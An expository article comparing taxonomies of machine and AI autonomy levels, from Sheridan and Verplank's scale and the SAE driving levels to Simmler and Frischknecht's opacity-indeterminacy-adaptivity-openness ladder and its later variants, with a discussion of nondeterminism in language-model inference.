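# Taxonomies of AI autonomy levels: how adaptivity, output indeterminacy and self-reconfiguration are used to rank systems

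## Automation, autonomy and the idea of ranking systems by level

An autonomy level is a grade on a scale that runs from machines people operate by hand to machines that work without them. Such scales exist for cars, ships, aircraft, farm machinery, trains, mines and surgical robots, and more recently for AI software. Most give each system a single number. In *INSYTE*, a framework for classifying AI systems, Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025) say the levels help people in different trades compare systems and plan their development, but they think a single number leaves out too much.

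Part of the difficulty is that a level number can mean different things. A high level means on one scale that people have little left to do, and on another that the machine's behaviour is hard to predict or changes with experience. Many authors switch between these meanings without noticing. For example, Vagia and colleagues (2016) introduce *A literature review on the levels of automation during the years* as a survey of levels of autonomy since the end of the 1950s, but in the next sentence they compare taxonomies of levels of automation.

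### Who does what, and how independently

Automation means that a machine carries out a task, or part of one, that a person would otherwise do. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines it similarly, as a device's "independent accomplishment of a function" that a human used to perform. The word "independent" can be misleading here, because it means that nobody has to do the work by hand but does not specify how the machine selects its actions.

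Technical autonomy is the degree to which a machine independently determines how it carries out its task. The adjective "technical" distinguishes it from autonomy in moral philosophy, where, since Kant, an autonomous being is one that gives itself the laws it lives by. A car can be assigned an autonomy level without being autonomous in this moral sense.

Simmler and Frischknecht (2020) draw the distinction most clearly in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*. They reviewed the existing taxonomies and found two underlying questions: whether the human or the machine does each task, and how much freedom the machine has in completing the tasks it is given. They argue that any description of joint work between people and machines must answer both, and they illustrate this with two self-driving cars.

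The degree of automation depends on how much of the driving the machine does, so two cars that drive the whole way without human help both have the highest degree. They can still differ in technical autonomy. A fixed car always responds to the same information with the same predefined output and never changes its behaviour. A learning car ranks well above it in technical autonomy because it adapts as it gains experience and exchanges data with other systems.

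A passenger might never notice the difference between the fixed car and the learning car, but it would show after an accident. Investigators could feed the fixed car's recorded sensor data back into the same software and expect the same manoeuvre. With the learning car, they might find that the software had changed since the crash, or that the manoeuvre depended on a message from another vehicle that no one had kept. This is roughly why Simmler and Frischknecht, who write for legal and managerial readers, want autonomy on a separate axis. It affects whether people can predict, trace and explain what a machine does, and so bears on who should answer for it.

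A system can also combine high autonomy with low automation. A medical program that only suggests diagnoses and leaves every decision to the physician automates little of the task. But if it learns from earlier cases and gathers data from networks, it has more technical autonomy than a simple program that uses a fixed dataset and orders medication without anyone's approval.

Other researchers define autonomy differently. Porter and colleagues use the term for a system's capacity to accomplish objectives independently of human operational control, which is close to the question of who does what. On that definition alone, the two cars are equally autonomous. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, ties autonomy to beliefs. On this account, an autonomous system has an internal picture of the world and uses it to choose the actions it expects to succeed. The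 fixed car could meet this definition too, since it might estimate from its sensors whether the road ahead is slippery and set its speed accordingly, using rules that never change. Calling the learning car "more autonomous" therefore depends on a choice of definition, and a reasonable person could choose a different one.

### Ten levels for undersea robots

Levels of automation first appeared in descriptions of factory floors in the 1950s. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced the scale that most later authors built on. A teleoperator is a vehicle with sensors and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth at the time, and no one knew how to build a robot that could do varied underwater jobs alone, so the practical course was to give teleoperators some computer assistance and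 keep a person in charge.

That arrangement raised the question of who was in control at any moment. With one experimental arm of the period, an operator could store a string of commands for unscrewing a nut from a bolt and dropping it in a box, then run the string by pressing a button. The computer moved the arm while the commands ran, but the operator could take over again by pulling on the control stick.

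Sheridan and Verplank ranked divisions of labour between human and computer on a ten-level scale. At level 1 the human does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 5 the computer selects an action and performs it if the human approves. At level 7 the computer does the whole job and must then report what it did. At level 10 the computer determines whether to do the job and, if it does, whether the human should be told.

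On a motorway, a level 5 car proposes overtaking a lorry and waits for the driver's approval, while a level 7 car overtakes and then informs the driver. As the levels rise, the human goes from making the choice, to approving or vetoing it, to having only a right to be informed. The levels do not depend on how the computer selects an action, so the fixed car and the learning car would both rank near the top, with nothing in the ten descriptions to distinguish them.

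There is nothing special about having ten levels. Simmler and Frischknecht mention a scale with four levels and others with more than ten, and they think the number depends only on how much precision the scale's user wants. Such scales remain popular, and Feng and colleagues have made one for AI agents, graded by the role left to the agent's user. Sheridan was more cautious about these scales than many who borrowed the idea. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that he said in 2018 that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". He gave the US road-safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that did not suit their context.

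Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a machine's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. They graded each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic, instead of placing the whole system on a single scale.

A collision-warning system shows why this helps. It measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and calculates the time left before impact, so it does nearly all of the acquiring and analysing. Then it sounds an alarm, and the driver has to decide and brake. Any single number for this system would be a poor average of two high grades and two low ones. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to use the four grades when deciding what to automate and how far, and they stressed that automation changes human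 work as well as replacing it. (A driver with automatic steering has acquired a new job, which is to watch the steering.)

The finer grading does not distinguish between the two self-driving cars, though. Each acquires and analyses information, selects an action and carries it out without help, so each gets the top mark at all four stages. Dividing the task into smaller pieces shows more exactly who does what, but it does not show whether the machine will do its part the same way next year.

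### The driving levels

The best-known levels today are those for cars, set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. Engineers cite the document as J3016. Its six levels run from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and supervises. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to take over as long as the system stays within its conditions, such as a particular area, a type of road or good weather. Level 5 removes those restrictions. The two self-driving cars would both be Level 4 if their makers had designed them for one city, and both Level 5 if they could drive wherever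 a competent human could.

SAE International calls these levels nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that the numbers are labels, and warns against reading them as a ranking of how advanced the technology is. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 system that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. The manufacturer assigns the level based on the roles that the design gives to the system and the user, rather than on test results.

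SAE International also does not call any of this autonomy, and it lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term for several reasons. Robotics researchers once used the word only for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but looser usage made it a synonym for "automated". In law the word suggests self-government, whereas even the most advanced driving systems run algorithms and obey their users' commands. Nicols, an SAE spokesman, described them as "systems that follow an algorithm" in SAE Update's *Navigating the language of vehicle autonomy* (2022).

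The remaining reason is the most awkward for anyone who ranks machines by technical autonomy. According to SAE International, a vehicle that depends on outside parties for important functions, such as collecting data, is "cooperative rather than autonomous". *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) covers cooperation between vehicles separately. By this standard, the order of the two cars reverses if the learning car needs data from other systems. It then no longer counts as autonomous, while the fixed car still does as long as its own sensors suffice. The two rankings rely on different ordinary meanings of "independent". Simmler and Frischknecht count openness to other systems as a gain in autonomy because it makes the machine harder for people to predict, while SAE's engineers have self-sufficiency in mind.

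### Parameters, models and agents

The two cars differ in their software, and describing the difference takes a few terms from machine learning. A parameter is a number inside a program that shapes how the program turns inputs into outputs. For example, if a car brakes whenever it is less than *k* seconds behind the vehicle in front, *k* is a parameter. An engineer could set *k* to 2, or machine learning could find the value from data. In machine learning, a program tries some *k*, compares the resulting behaviour with recordings of good driving, shifts *k* in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The procedure for shifting *k* is the update rule, and the resulting program, with its parameters in place, is a trained model. Large models have billions of parameters, which engineers also call weights, and hardly any of them has a meaning as plain as *k*'s.

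A frozen model is a trained model whose weights no longer change during use. With *k* frozen at 2, the car does not brake at a gap of 2.2 seconds, however long it is in use. If the update rule keeps running, a month on icy roads might raise *k* to 2.4, and the car would then brake at that same gap.

The fixed car's behaviour stays constant because the car doesn't keep learning once it is on the road. Simmler and Frischknecht attribute this constancy to the absence of machine learning, but a car with a frozen machine-learned model can be just as constant, provided that nothing random enters the calculation.

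An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps with little direct supervision. It chooses an action, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next one. Developers now mostly build agents by connecting a large language model, a trained model that produces text, to tools such as a web browser. An agent with the task of getting a car repaired might look up garages, compare dates and fill in a booking form, then try the next garage if the form fails. The model's weights usually stay frozen throughout, as in the fixed car. But like the learning car, the agent takes in outside data, since every page it opens becomes part of its input and nobody chose those pages in advance. It is therefore unclear where such an agent belongs on a ladder of technical autonomy.

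Such taxonomies rank systems largely by three criteria. Output indeterminacy means that the same input does not always lead to the same output. Adaptivity means that a system changes its behaviour in operation in response to experience or changed conditions. Self-reconfiguration is a deeper change, in which the system alters its own parameters, components or structure while in use.

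## How a ladder is built from technical properties

A property-based ladder ranks systems by technical features, such as whether they learn in operation, instead of by the work that remains for people. AI agents are not usually ranked this way. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, lists three bases for measuring an agent's level of autonomy: how well it performs tasks, what role it plays towards the user, and what role the user plays towards it. An assessor could apply all three without knowing whether the agent's software changes, but would need to know this to use the ladder that Simmler and Frischknecht published online in July 2020. At least two later groups have built their own versions of that ladder.

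### From a literature review to two axes

Simmler and Frischknecht searched research databases for terms such as "technology" and "taxonomy", and built on existing classifications where they could. They then chose the axes, keeping only parameters that strongly shaped how people and machines work together and brought out differences between the two. Next they divided each axis into levels, starting a new level wherever the machine took on a new task or capability. Finally they checked that people with little or no technical expertise could understand and use the result.

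The boundaries between levels are based mainly on social effects, meaning how people perceive the machine and whom they hold responsible for what it does. The ladder therefore partly measures how independent a machine seems. An engineer who cared mainly about how hard a system is to test might have drawn the boundaries elsewhere.

Simmler and Frischknecht took four of the five levels on their automation axis from Endsley's 1987 work on expert systems for cockpits, and the fifth from Weyer (2006). The resulting scale is close to a shortened version of Sheridan and Verplank's, and runs from a machine that only suggests options to one that acts without informing anyone. It has no level for purely manual work because Simmler and Frischknecht wanted to classify only work that people and machines do together.

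They found no scale of technical autonomy that suited them. Much of the research on what makes a machine an agent listed abilities without explaining how they relate to one another. Researchers also disagreed about which abilities to list. Some treated adaptivity as necessary for technical agency, while Franklin and Graesser (1997) thought it optional. A study of what consumers regard as an intelligent product even included personality. Other researchers had proposed levels of agency rather than of technical autonomy. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer (2002), for example, distinguished causing a change, recognising alternative actions and acting intentionally.

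Simmler and Frischknecht took from this literature the four properties they considered most crucial: opacity, output indeterminacy, adaptivity and openness. They had to use judgement, since the review does not imply that there should be exactly four.

The finished taxonomy is a grid of five levels of automation by five levels of autonomy. The diagnostic program that learns but only makes suggestions is at automation level 1 and autonomy level 5. The fixed car and the learning car are both at automation level 5, and their autonomy levels depend on four questions.

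### Four yes/no questions

The questions are simple enough for a lawyer or manager to put to a supplier:

- Can a user or observer trace how the system gets from its input to its output? (opacity)
- Does the same input always lead to the same output? (output indeterminacy)
- Can the system learn from its experience? (adaptivity)
- Can the system expand its original input, by cooperating with other systems or by gathering data flexibly? (openness)

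A "no" to the questions about tracing and repeatable output counts towards autonomy, as does a "yes" to the questions about learning and expanding input. If the fixed car's rules are fully documented, its answers, in that order, are yes, yes, no, no. The learning car's answers would be no, no, yes, yes.

Opacity is perhaps the oddest of the four marks of autonomy. Simmler and Frischknecht include it because people tend to call a machine autonomous when they cannot trace what it does. But traceability depends on the person as well as the machine. If a bank scores loan applicants with a secret formula, its programmers can trace the scores but the applicants cannot, and the phrase "user and/or observer" in the original question leaves unclear whose view counts. Publishing the formula would make the system less autonomous in the applicants' eyes without any change to its code. Large neural networks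 are harder to make traceable, because even a developer who can inspect every weight often cannot explain why a particular input led to a particular output.

Computer scientists usually call a program deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. Simmler and Frischknecht call such programs "determined" and reserve "deterministic" for those whose every step people can also trace. In their terms, a neural network with no randomness is therefore determined but not deterministic.

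A system needs more than a connection to count as open. A car that receives the colour of the next traffic light over a fixed radio channel would not qualify, because its designers chose that channel and know what can arrive on it. They could not know in advance what the car would receive, or from whom, if it accepted messages from any nearby vehicle. Simmler and Frischknecht add that machines working together can sometimes solve problems that none could solve alone, by coordinating in ways no programmer specified. In their view, adaptivity, like openness, makes a system harder to predict and less dependent on its operators. All four properties are therefore tied to how well people can predict the machine and follow what it does.

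Simmler and Frischknecht admit that yes/no answers are a simplification, because a system can have each property to some degree, but they accept this to keep the taxonomy practical. They set no thresholds, so whoever applies the taxonomy has to decide how much of a property is enough for a "yes". A car that adjusts one braking parameter once a month and a car that retrains its whole driving model every night would both count as able to learn. Allowing a third answer, "partly", would separate them, but it would raise the number of possible sets of answers from 2⁴ = 16 to 3⁴ = 81, which is probably too many for the managers and lawyers the taxonomy was written for.

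### The five levels

Level 1 is the deterministic system, which has none of the four properties. Simmler and Frischknecht's example is a simple calculator. People can predict what it will do and trace how it does it, and it cannot learn or take in anything its designers did not plan for.

Level 2, the non-transparent system, adds opacity. In the example, a system weighs several parameters to reach a decision. The same values always produce the same result, but the operator cannot fully trace how the system weighted them in an individual case.

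At level 3, the "indetermined" system, the output varies as well. A programmer might build in a chance factor for this purpose, or link the program to some outside variable whose value nobody knows at the time of programming. (The outside variable makes the output indeterminate only if it does not count as part of the input.)

Level 4 is the adaptable system, which learns from its own data and changes the basis of its own behaviour. Output can also vary at level 3, but the variation comes from something a programmer put in, and the program itself does not change. The example given for level 4 is a system "drawing upon a machine learning algorithm". This presumably means one that is still learning, although the wording could also cover a frozen model.

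Level 5 is the open system, which has all four properties. The example is a machine-learning system connected to an internet database, where it finds new data to learn from. It is no longer limited to predefined input or its own experience, and no programmer or operator fully controls what it takes in.

The order has some logic. Simmler and Frischknecht argue that once a system can learn, people can no longer fully predict or trace it, because its input and its route to the output may both change. If so, adaptive systems are also opaque and indeterminate, and adaptivity has to come after those two properties. The other steps have weaker support. A dice-rolling program with published code has varying output but isn't opaque, since anyone can read how it works. A program can also find new sources of data without learning from them.

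*Technical autonomy in human-machine collaboration* (2022), a doctoral thesis from the University of St. Gallen that includes the taxonomy as its first article, reports two online experiments on whether people notice the levels. One tested how 288 participants perceived technical systems in general, and the other gave 341 participants decision-making scenarios set in organisations. Participants saw more agency and competence in highly autonomous systems than in less autonomous ones, and were more willing to rely on them. The effect was clearest when the system was described as adaptive, or as both adaptive and open.

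Simmler and Frischknecht wanted a new level wherever perceptions shift, so the participants' answers are reasonable support for separating levels 4 and 5 from the rest. The case for three distinct levels below them is weaker. The participants were also responding to descriptions, so their answers cannot show whether a level 4 machine is more independent than a level 3 one. The answers show that calling a system adaptive makes people more willing to trust it. This is a slight problem for the ladder, because its higher levels call for more monitoring.

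### Sixteen combinations, five levels

Four yes/no properties allow 16 combinations. Simmler and Frischknecht define levels for five of them, one for each number of properties from zero to four, which leaves 11 combinations without a level. For instance, of the four kinds of system with exactly one property, only the opaque kind has a level.

A system can fall into a gap between levels. For example, a price-comparison program might follow fixed, published rules but search the internet for shops its programmers had never heard of. People can trace its steps, the same prices always lead to the same recommendation, and it learns nothing from one search to the next. But it is open, because it can expand its own input. The program has no level, because level 1 is only for closed systems and level 5 is only for open systems that are also opaque, indeterminate and adaptive.

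The five levels are mutually exclusive but not exhaustive, which is a defect by the usual standard for taxonomies. *An Improved Method for Taxonomy Development* defines a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive characteristics, so that every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. The four questions meet that standard, at least after someone has set the thresholds.

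In *Taxonomy development in information systems*, which Simmler and Frischknecht cite, Nickerson, Varshney and colleagues kept their dimensions separate. They sorted mobile applications by seven dimensions with fifteen characteristics in total, then looked for combinations that no existing application had, to find ideas for new products. By contrast, a combination that has no level on the autonomy ladder may describe systems already in use.

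Simmler and Frischknecht could reply that some of the 11 missing combinations are impossible. If learning always makes a system opaque and its output indeterminate, six of the eight combinations that include adaptivity cannot occur, which leaves ten in all. Five of those still have no level: the transparent program with random output, such as the dice roller, and four kinds of open system that cannot learn, including the price-comparison program.

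The order of the levels is also a choice. Each level adds one property to the level below, in the order opacity, indeterminacy, adaptivity, openness. Four properties can be added in 4! = 24 different orders. All 24 ladders have the same bottom level, with none of the properties, and the same top level, with all of them, but they differ in which systems fall on the three levels between. Even if adaptivity must come after opacity and indeterminacy, eight orders remain, and choosing among them still requires a reason.

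Some systems can be ranked without first choosing an order for the properties. It seems safe to say that one system is more autonomous than another if it has all the other's properties and at least one more. This rule produces a partial order, which *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (Mwafise, 2024) describes as a way of comparing things without forcing every pair to be comparable.

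The 16 combinations form 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. When the rule ranks one system above another, each property is present in both systems, absent from both, or present only in the higher-ranked one. Three possibilities for each of four properties give 3⁴ = 81 cases. In 16 of these the two combinations are identical, which leaves 81 − 16 = 65 ranked pairs. The other 55 pairs, nearly half, cannot be ranked without a further rule.

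The price-comparison program and the bank's secret formula are one of the 55 pairs. The program is open but traceable, and the formula is opaque but closed, so each has a property that the other lacks. Counting properties does not always help, because in 28 of the 55 pairs the system with more properties still lacks at least one that the other has. The ladder does not show these differences, since any two of its five levels are comparable. Mwafise calls such a set a chain.

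Mwafise notes that a partial order can always be turned into a full ranking, but there is usually more than one way to do it. Mwafise's example has four elements and two constraints (1 comes before 2, and 3 comes before 4), and it allows six rankings. The 16 combinations of properties allow 1,680,384 rankings.

Most of those rankings would be silly, but at least two ways to fill the gaps are sensible. An assessor could count the system's properties and add one, which puts the price-comparison program at level 2. Or the assessor could use the highest property on Simmler and Frischknecht's ladder that the system has, which puts the same program at level 5 because it is open. Both rules reproduce all five published levels, so an assessor cannot determine from the levels alone which rule to use.

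Another option is to leave some systems unranked. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) divides the decisions inside a system into its own set of levels, and describes each system by its "adaptive range", the whole set of levels at which it can adapt without human intervention. If each of two systems can revise something the other cannot, the description records both facts without ranking either system above the other.

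### Two later versions

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) adapts the ladder for people who write safety standards for general-purpose AI. It defines autonomy as the ability to carry out long sequences of actions in complex environments without needing human supervision or correction, but its ladder measures neither the length of the sequences nor the complexity of the environment. The ladder has five properties and six levels because the paper splits openness into cooperation and self-modification, its term for self-reconfiguration.

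Later authors added self-modification to the taxonomy rather than splitting it off from openness, which did not originally include it. Simmler and Frischknecht's question about openness is about a system's inputs, specifically whether it can cooperate with other systems and find new data. None of their four questions is about whether a system can alter its own components or structure. Adaptivity comes closest, since a system that learns changes the basis of its behaviour, often by changing its own parameters. But a car that learns to brake earlier on ice has not rebuilt its software.

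The split also loses part of what Simmler and Frischknecht mean by openness. Gipiškis and colleagues define cooperation as adjusting one's interactions with the environment with the help of other agents, for example by having a human help add an input channel. The price-comparison program is open in Simmler and Frischknecht's sense, but it finds new shops by itself, so it is hard to say whether it cooperates.

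The sixth level is the "autopoietic" system, a term from biology for things that produce themselves. A system qualifies if it has the other required properties and either modifies itself or copies itself without human aid. A program could have either of these abilities without the other.

Gipiškis and colleagues describe level 2 as non-transparent but levels 3 to 6 as transparent. Read literally, this means that a system moving from level 2 to level 3 starts to vary its output and also becomes traceable. Level 2 would then have a property that all the levels above it lack, so the six levels would no longer form a chain in which each level includes the properties of the one below. This is probably a slip, since they treat higher levels as carrying all the risks of lower ones. It could still cause trouble in a text meant for standards, because people may apply the wording literally.

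The fifth property makes the ranking problem somewhat worse. There are now 32 combinations, 26 of which have no level. By the same counting as before, 285 of the 496 pairs (57%) cannot be ranked without a further rule, compared with 46% for four properties.

*Extended Creativity* (Gaggioli, Bartolotta and colleagues, 2025) uses the ladder for a different purpose, to describe how people and AI systems create things together. It pairs technical autonomy with perceived agency, the extent to which people experience the system as an influential participant. Simmler and Frischknecht had used social perception to help set the boundaries between autonomy levels. Giving perception its own axis seems cleaner, because a machine can then appear more independent to its users without changing its technical level.

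Their first two levels match the original, with a better example for level 2: a trained neural network that does not adapt in real time. They then change the order, so that level 3 is "deterministic but adaptive" and variable output appears only at level 4. Level 3 systems keep a consistent internal logic but modify their behaviour in response to users or surroundings. They say they have adapted the taxonomy but do not explain this swap when they set out the levels.

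The swap puts them at odds with Simmler and Frischknecht, who hold that a learning system cannot be fully determined. The two positions may be compatible if "consistent internal logic" means that the system follows a fixed update rule, so that someone could work out its next output from its whole history but not from the latest input alone.

Gaggioli and colleagues do not specify whether their upper levels are opaque, as they are in the original. If they are, their sequence is another of the 24 orders. It swaps two neighbouring steps, so only the combination at level 3 changes.

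They also add new properties at level 5, where "open and co-evolving" systems continuously update their models, interact with complex environments and potentially revise their goals or parameters. Revising a goal goes further than revising a parameter. For example, a car that starts to put saving fuel ahead of arriving on time has changed what it is trying to achieve, whereas changing its braking distance only affects how it drives. The word "potentially" leaves it unclear whether a system must be able to revise either one to reach level 5.

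Simmler and Frischknecht wrote that their taxonomy covered only what was possible at the time and that others could easily extend it. Gaggioli and colleagues report that current systems are beginning to show characteristics of level 5, which people considered largely theoretical until recently, and suggest that future frameworks may need finer distinctions near the top.

Side by side, the three ladders start out alike and part at level 3:

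| Level | Simmler and Frischknecht | Gipiškis and colleagues | Gaggioli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deterministic: none of the four properties | Deterministic: none of the five properties | Transparent and deterministic |
| 2 | Non-transparent: opaque | Non-transparent: opaque | Opaque but deterministic |
| 3 | Indetermined: opaque, with varying output | Indeterministic: transparent, with varying output | Deterministic but adaptive |
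| 4 | Adaptable: as level 3, and learns | Adaptable: as level 3, and learns | Indeterminate and adaptive |
| 5 | Open: as level 4, and can expand its input | Cooperative: as level 4, and cooperates | Open and co-evolving: updates its models and may revise goals or parameters |
| 6 | None | Autopoietic: as level 5, and modifies or copies itself | None |
| Frozen language model with random sampling | Level 3 | No listed level | No listed level |

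### A frozen language model on the three ladders

Some language models have frozen weights, have no connection to the internet or other systems, and treat every prompt as a fresh start. Such a model writes an answer by repeatedly calculating a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Nobody can fully trace how the model arrives at its probabilities. The model learns nothing from use and cannot seek input beyond the prompt.

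This is a level 3 system on Simmler and Frischknecht's ladder because it is opaque and indeterminate but neither adaptive nor open. Random sampling fits their example of a chance factor built in to vary the output. The system is easy to place on the ladder, although few of the ladder's first readers in 2020 would have used a product of this kind.

None of the four questions concerns ability, so a small model that can barely finish a sentence and a very capable one are both at level 3 if both are frozen, sampled at random and cut off from other systems. A single setting can also change the level. If an operator makes the software always pick the most probable word, and nothing else varies, the output becomes repeatable and the model drops to level 2, even though the weights it learned in training haven't changed.

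The model fits no level of the ladder by Gipiškis and colleagues as written. Its output is too variable for level 2, which requires determined output, and the model is too opaque for levels 3 to 6, which require transparency. If "transparent" is a mistake, correcting it puts the model at level 3 again.

The ladder of Gaggioli and colleagues cannot be fixed as easily. Level 2 fits a trained network that does not adapt, but only if its output is deterministic. Levels 3 and 4 are both for adaptive systems. Because the ladder introduces adaptivity before indeterminacy, it has no level for a system that cannot learn but whose output varies.

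They nevertheless place systems such as GPT-4 and the image generators DALL-E and Midjourney between levels 3 and 4, because these systems adjust their output to a user's selections and reactions and keep track of earlier exchanges. This is a looser sense of adaptivity, which requires only that a system respond to what the user just wrote. It fits badly with their level 2, where a trained network "cannot adjust to new inputs or feedback". A chatbot with a frozen model can use a correction in its next reply, but the conversation does not change its weights.

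## Output indeterminacy as a criterion

The question about repeatable output looks like the easiest to answer of the four behind Simmler and Frischknecht's autonomy scale. An assessor gives the system input A, notes output B, then enters A again. If the system produces something other than B, its output is indeterminate. The assessor doesn't have to read the code or judge whether a user could follow it.

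The assessor has to decide what belongs to input A, and reasonable people can disagree about this, so the same machine may get different levels.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

Some programs vary their output by design, such as a music player on shuffle or a chatbot that draws each word at random. Most such software doesn't use real chance. It calculates a random-looking series of numbers from a starting number, called the seed. The same seed always produces the same series, and therefore the same playlist in the music player.

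Hidden memory has a similar effect without any randomness. On many pocket calculators, 2 + 3 = gives 5, and each further press of the = key adds another 3, giving 8 and then 11, because the calculator has stored the last operation. The self-driving car that learns is a more elaborate case.

The output of other programs depends on outside information that the user doesn't see. A currency converter turns 100 euros into a different number of dollars on Monday than on Tuesday because it looks up the exchange rate.

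The least obvious source of variation is rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Because computers round numbers, the result of a long sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. In most programs the difference is too small to notice, but it can cause a language model to produce a different sentence.

In all these cases the variation disappears if the assessor counts more things as input:

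| Source of variation | Example | What to add to the input |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate random sampling | Shuffled playlist | The seed |
| Hidden memory | Repeated = key, learning car | The stored state, or the whole history of inputs |
| Unknown outside input | Currency converter | The exchange rate |
| Numerical effects | Language model on a shared server | The hardware and the number of requests it is handling |

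### What counts as the input

On the narrowest reading, only the latest input counts. It then follows that every system that learns has indeterminate output. A system that has changed its behaviour must respond to at least one input differently than before, and for that input the same A has led to two different Bs. No system can therefore be adaptive and determinate at once. This rules out four of the 16 combinations of properties and leaves 12. (The stricter count of ten also assumes that learning makes a system opaque, which needs a separate argument.)

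Adaptivity and output indeterminacy are not independent. A system that learns also counts as indeterminate, so the ranking partly counts the same thing twice. But an indeterminate system need not be adaptive, since a dice-rolling program varies its output without learning anything.

The narrow reading also causes a problem at level 1, for which Simmler and Frischknecht's example is a simple calculator. If the input is only the latest key press, a calculator whose = key repeats the last operation has indeterminate output, because the same key press can give different results. The calculator is still traceable and closed and cannot learn, so it fits none of the levels.

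It is reasonable to treat every key press since someone switched the calculator on as its input. By the same reasoning, the learning car's input is everything its sensors have recorded since it left the factory. Given that record and a fixed update rule, the car's braking is repeatable too, as long as nothing random enters the calculation. A year of sensor data is much harder to store and replay than a few key presses, but that is a practical difference, and the yes/no question doesn't specify how much history to count as input.

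Simmler and Frischknecht's text supports both readings. Besides the test with A and B, they use a definition from Müller-Hengstenberg and Kirn (2016), under which a system is determined if each of its possible conditions leads unambiguously to one next condition. The learning car's condition includes its current parameters, so without randomness the car is determined under this definition, although it fails the test with A and B.

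On the broadest reading, the input includes the history, the seed and everything the program looks up, which makes most software determinate. Programmers rely on this when they replay a recorded failure to find a bug. The few exceptions include devices that generate random numbers by measuring electrical noise. Levels 3 to 5 all require indeterminate output, so almost no systems would qualify for them.

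The criterion is only useful somewhere between these extremes. For Simmler and Frischknecht's legal purposes, a workable rule might count as input whatever the people concerned can record and supply again. The same car would then be determinate to a crash investigator with full logs but indeterminate to a passenger. Indeterminacy would therefore depend on the observer, much as opacity does.

### A thousand replies to one prompt

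*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, showed that a chatbot on a shared server may give different answers to the same prompt, even when its weights are fixed and it always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Using that setting, the researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and had it write 1,000 tokens each time.

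There were 80 different replies. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random had less than an 8% chance of being identical.

All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to and including the date of Feynman's birth. At the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City, so an assessor who compared only the facts would have found no difference at that point. An assessor who had asked for 100-token replies would have seen 1,000 identical texts and recorded the output as determinate.

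The cause was rounding. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because it cannot store enough digits to keep the 0.1. If it subtracts first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model calculates its probabilities from very long sums, so a different order of addition can shift them slightly. When the two most probable tokens are almost tied, a tiny shift can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on the token it picked.

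The reply a user receives can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and its numerical routines divide up their sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Many engineers thought the order of the additions changed because the parts of a processor work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines found that this was not the explanation. It multiplied the same two tables of numbers repeatedly on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time.

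The researchers then replaced the routines with ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies were now identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the best version of them.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors, like batch size, can cause numerical differences that change a model's replies. The problem is worse for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, because a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

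On Simmler and Frischknecht's scale, the ordinary service is at level 3 for its users, who cannot make it reproduce an output. It is at level 2 for an operator who knows every request, because the server as a whole is deterministic. Thinking Machines makes the same distinction, writing that for an individual user "the other concurrent users are not an 'input' to the system". With the new routines, the service is at level 2 for everyone, although the model is unchanged.

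Whether a change of numerical routines should lower an autonomy level depends on what the level is for. Lowering it makes sense if the level is meant to indicate how easily people can reproduce and check what a machine did, since someone investigating a harmful reply could now regenerate it. But if the level is meant to indicate how independently the machine determines its actions, it is hard to see why the order of some additions should matter. The model had no more freedom in the eight replies that said "New York City" than in the others, and the new routines did not take any away. Simmler and Frischknecht treat unpredictability as part of autonomy, so they would have to accept the lower level.

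### Can a deterministic system be autonomous?

Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, argued that unpredictable behaviour is not what makes a system autonomous. They compared a dog with a chess computer. Most people would call the dog autonomous but not the computer, even though no dog can play chess. Predictability might seem to explain the difference, because the computer does what its program dictates, whereas nobody can be sure what the dog will do.

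Covrigaru and Lindsay argue that determinism does not explain the difference in autonomy between a dog and a computer. On what they call the standard scientific view, dogs and people are physical systems whose behaviour is in principle as deterministic as a computer's. They acknowledge that quantum physics involves real chance, but note that scientists generally assume it makes no difference at the scale of an animal's behaviour. They also cite chaos theory, which shows that a system can follow exact laws and still be impossible to predict, so a dog's unpredictability is not evidence against determinism.

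They also think that randomness would not be enough. A program could generate its own goals at random from some preset range, and they do not regard that as autonomy. (Their own criterion is the ability to select among several independent goals.)

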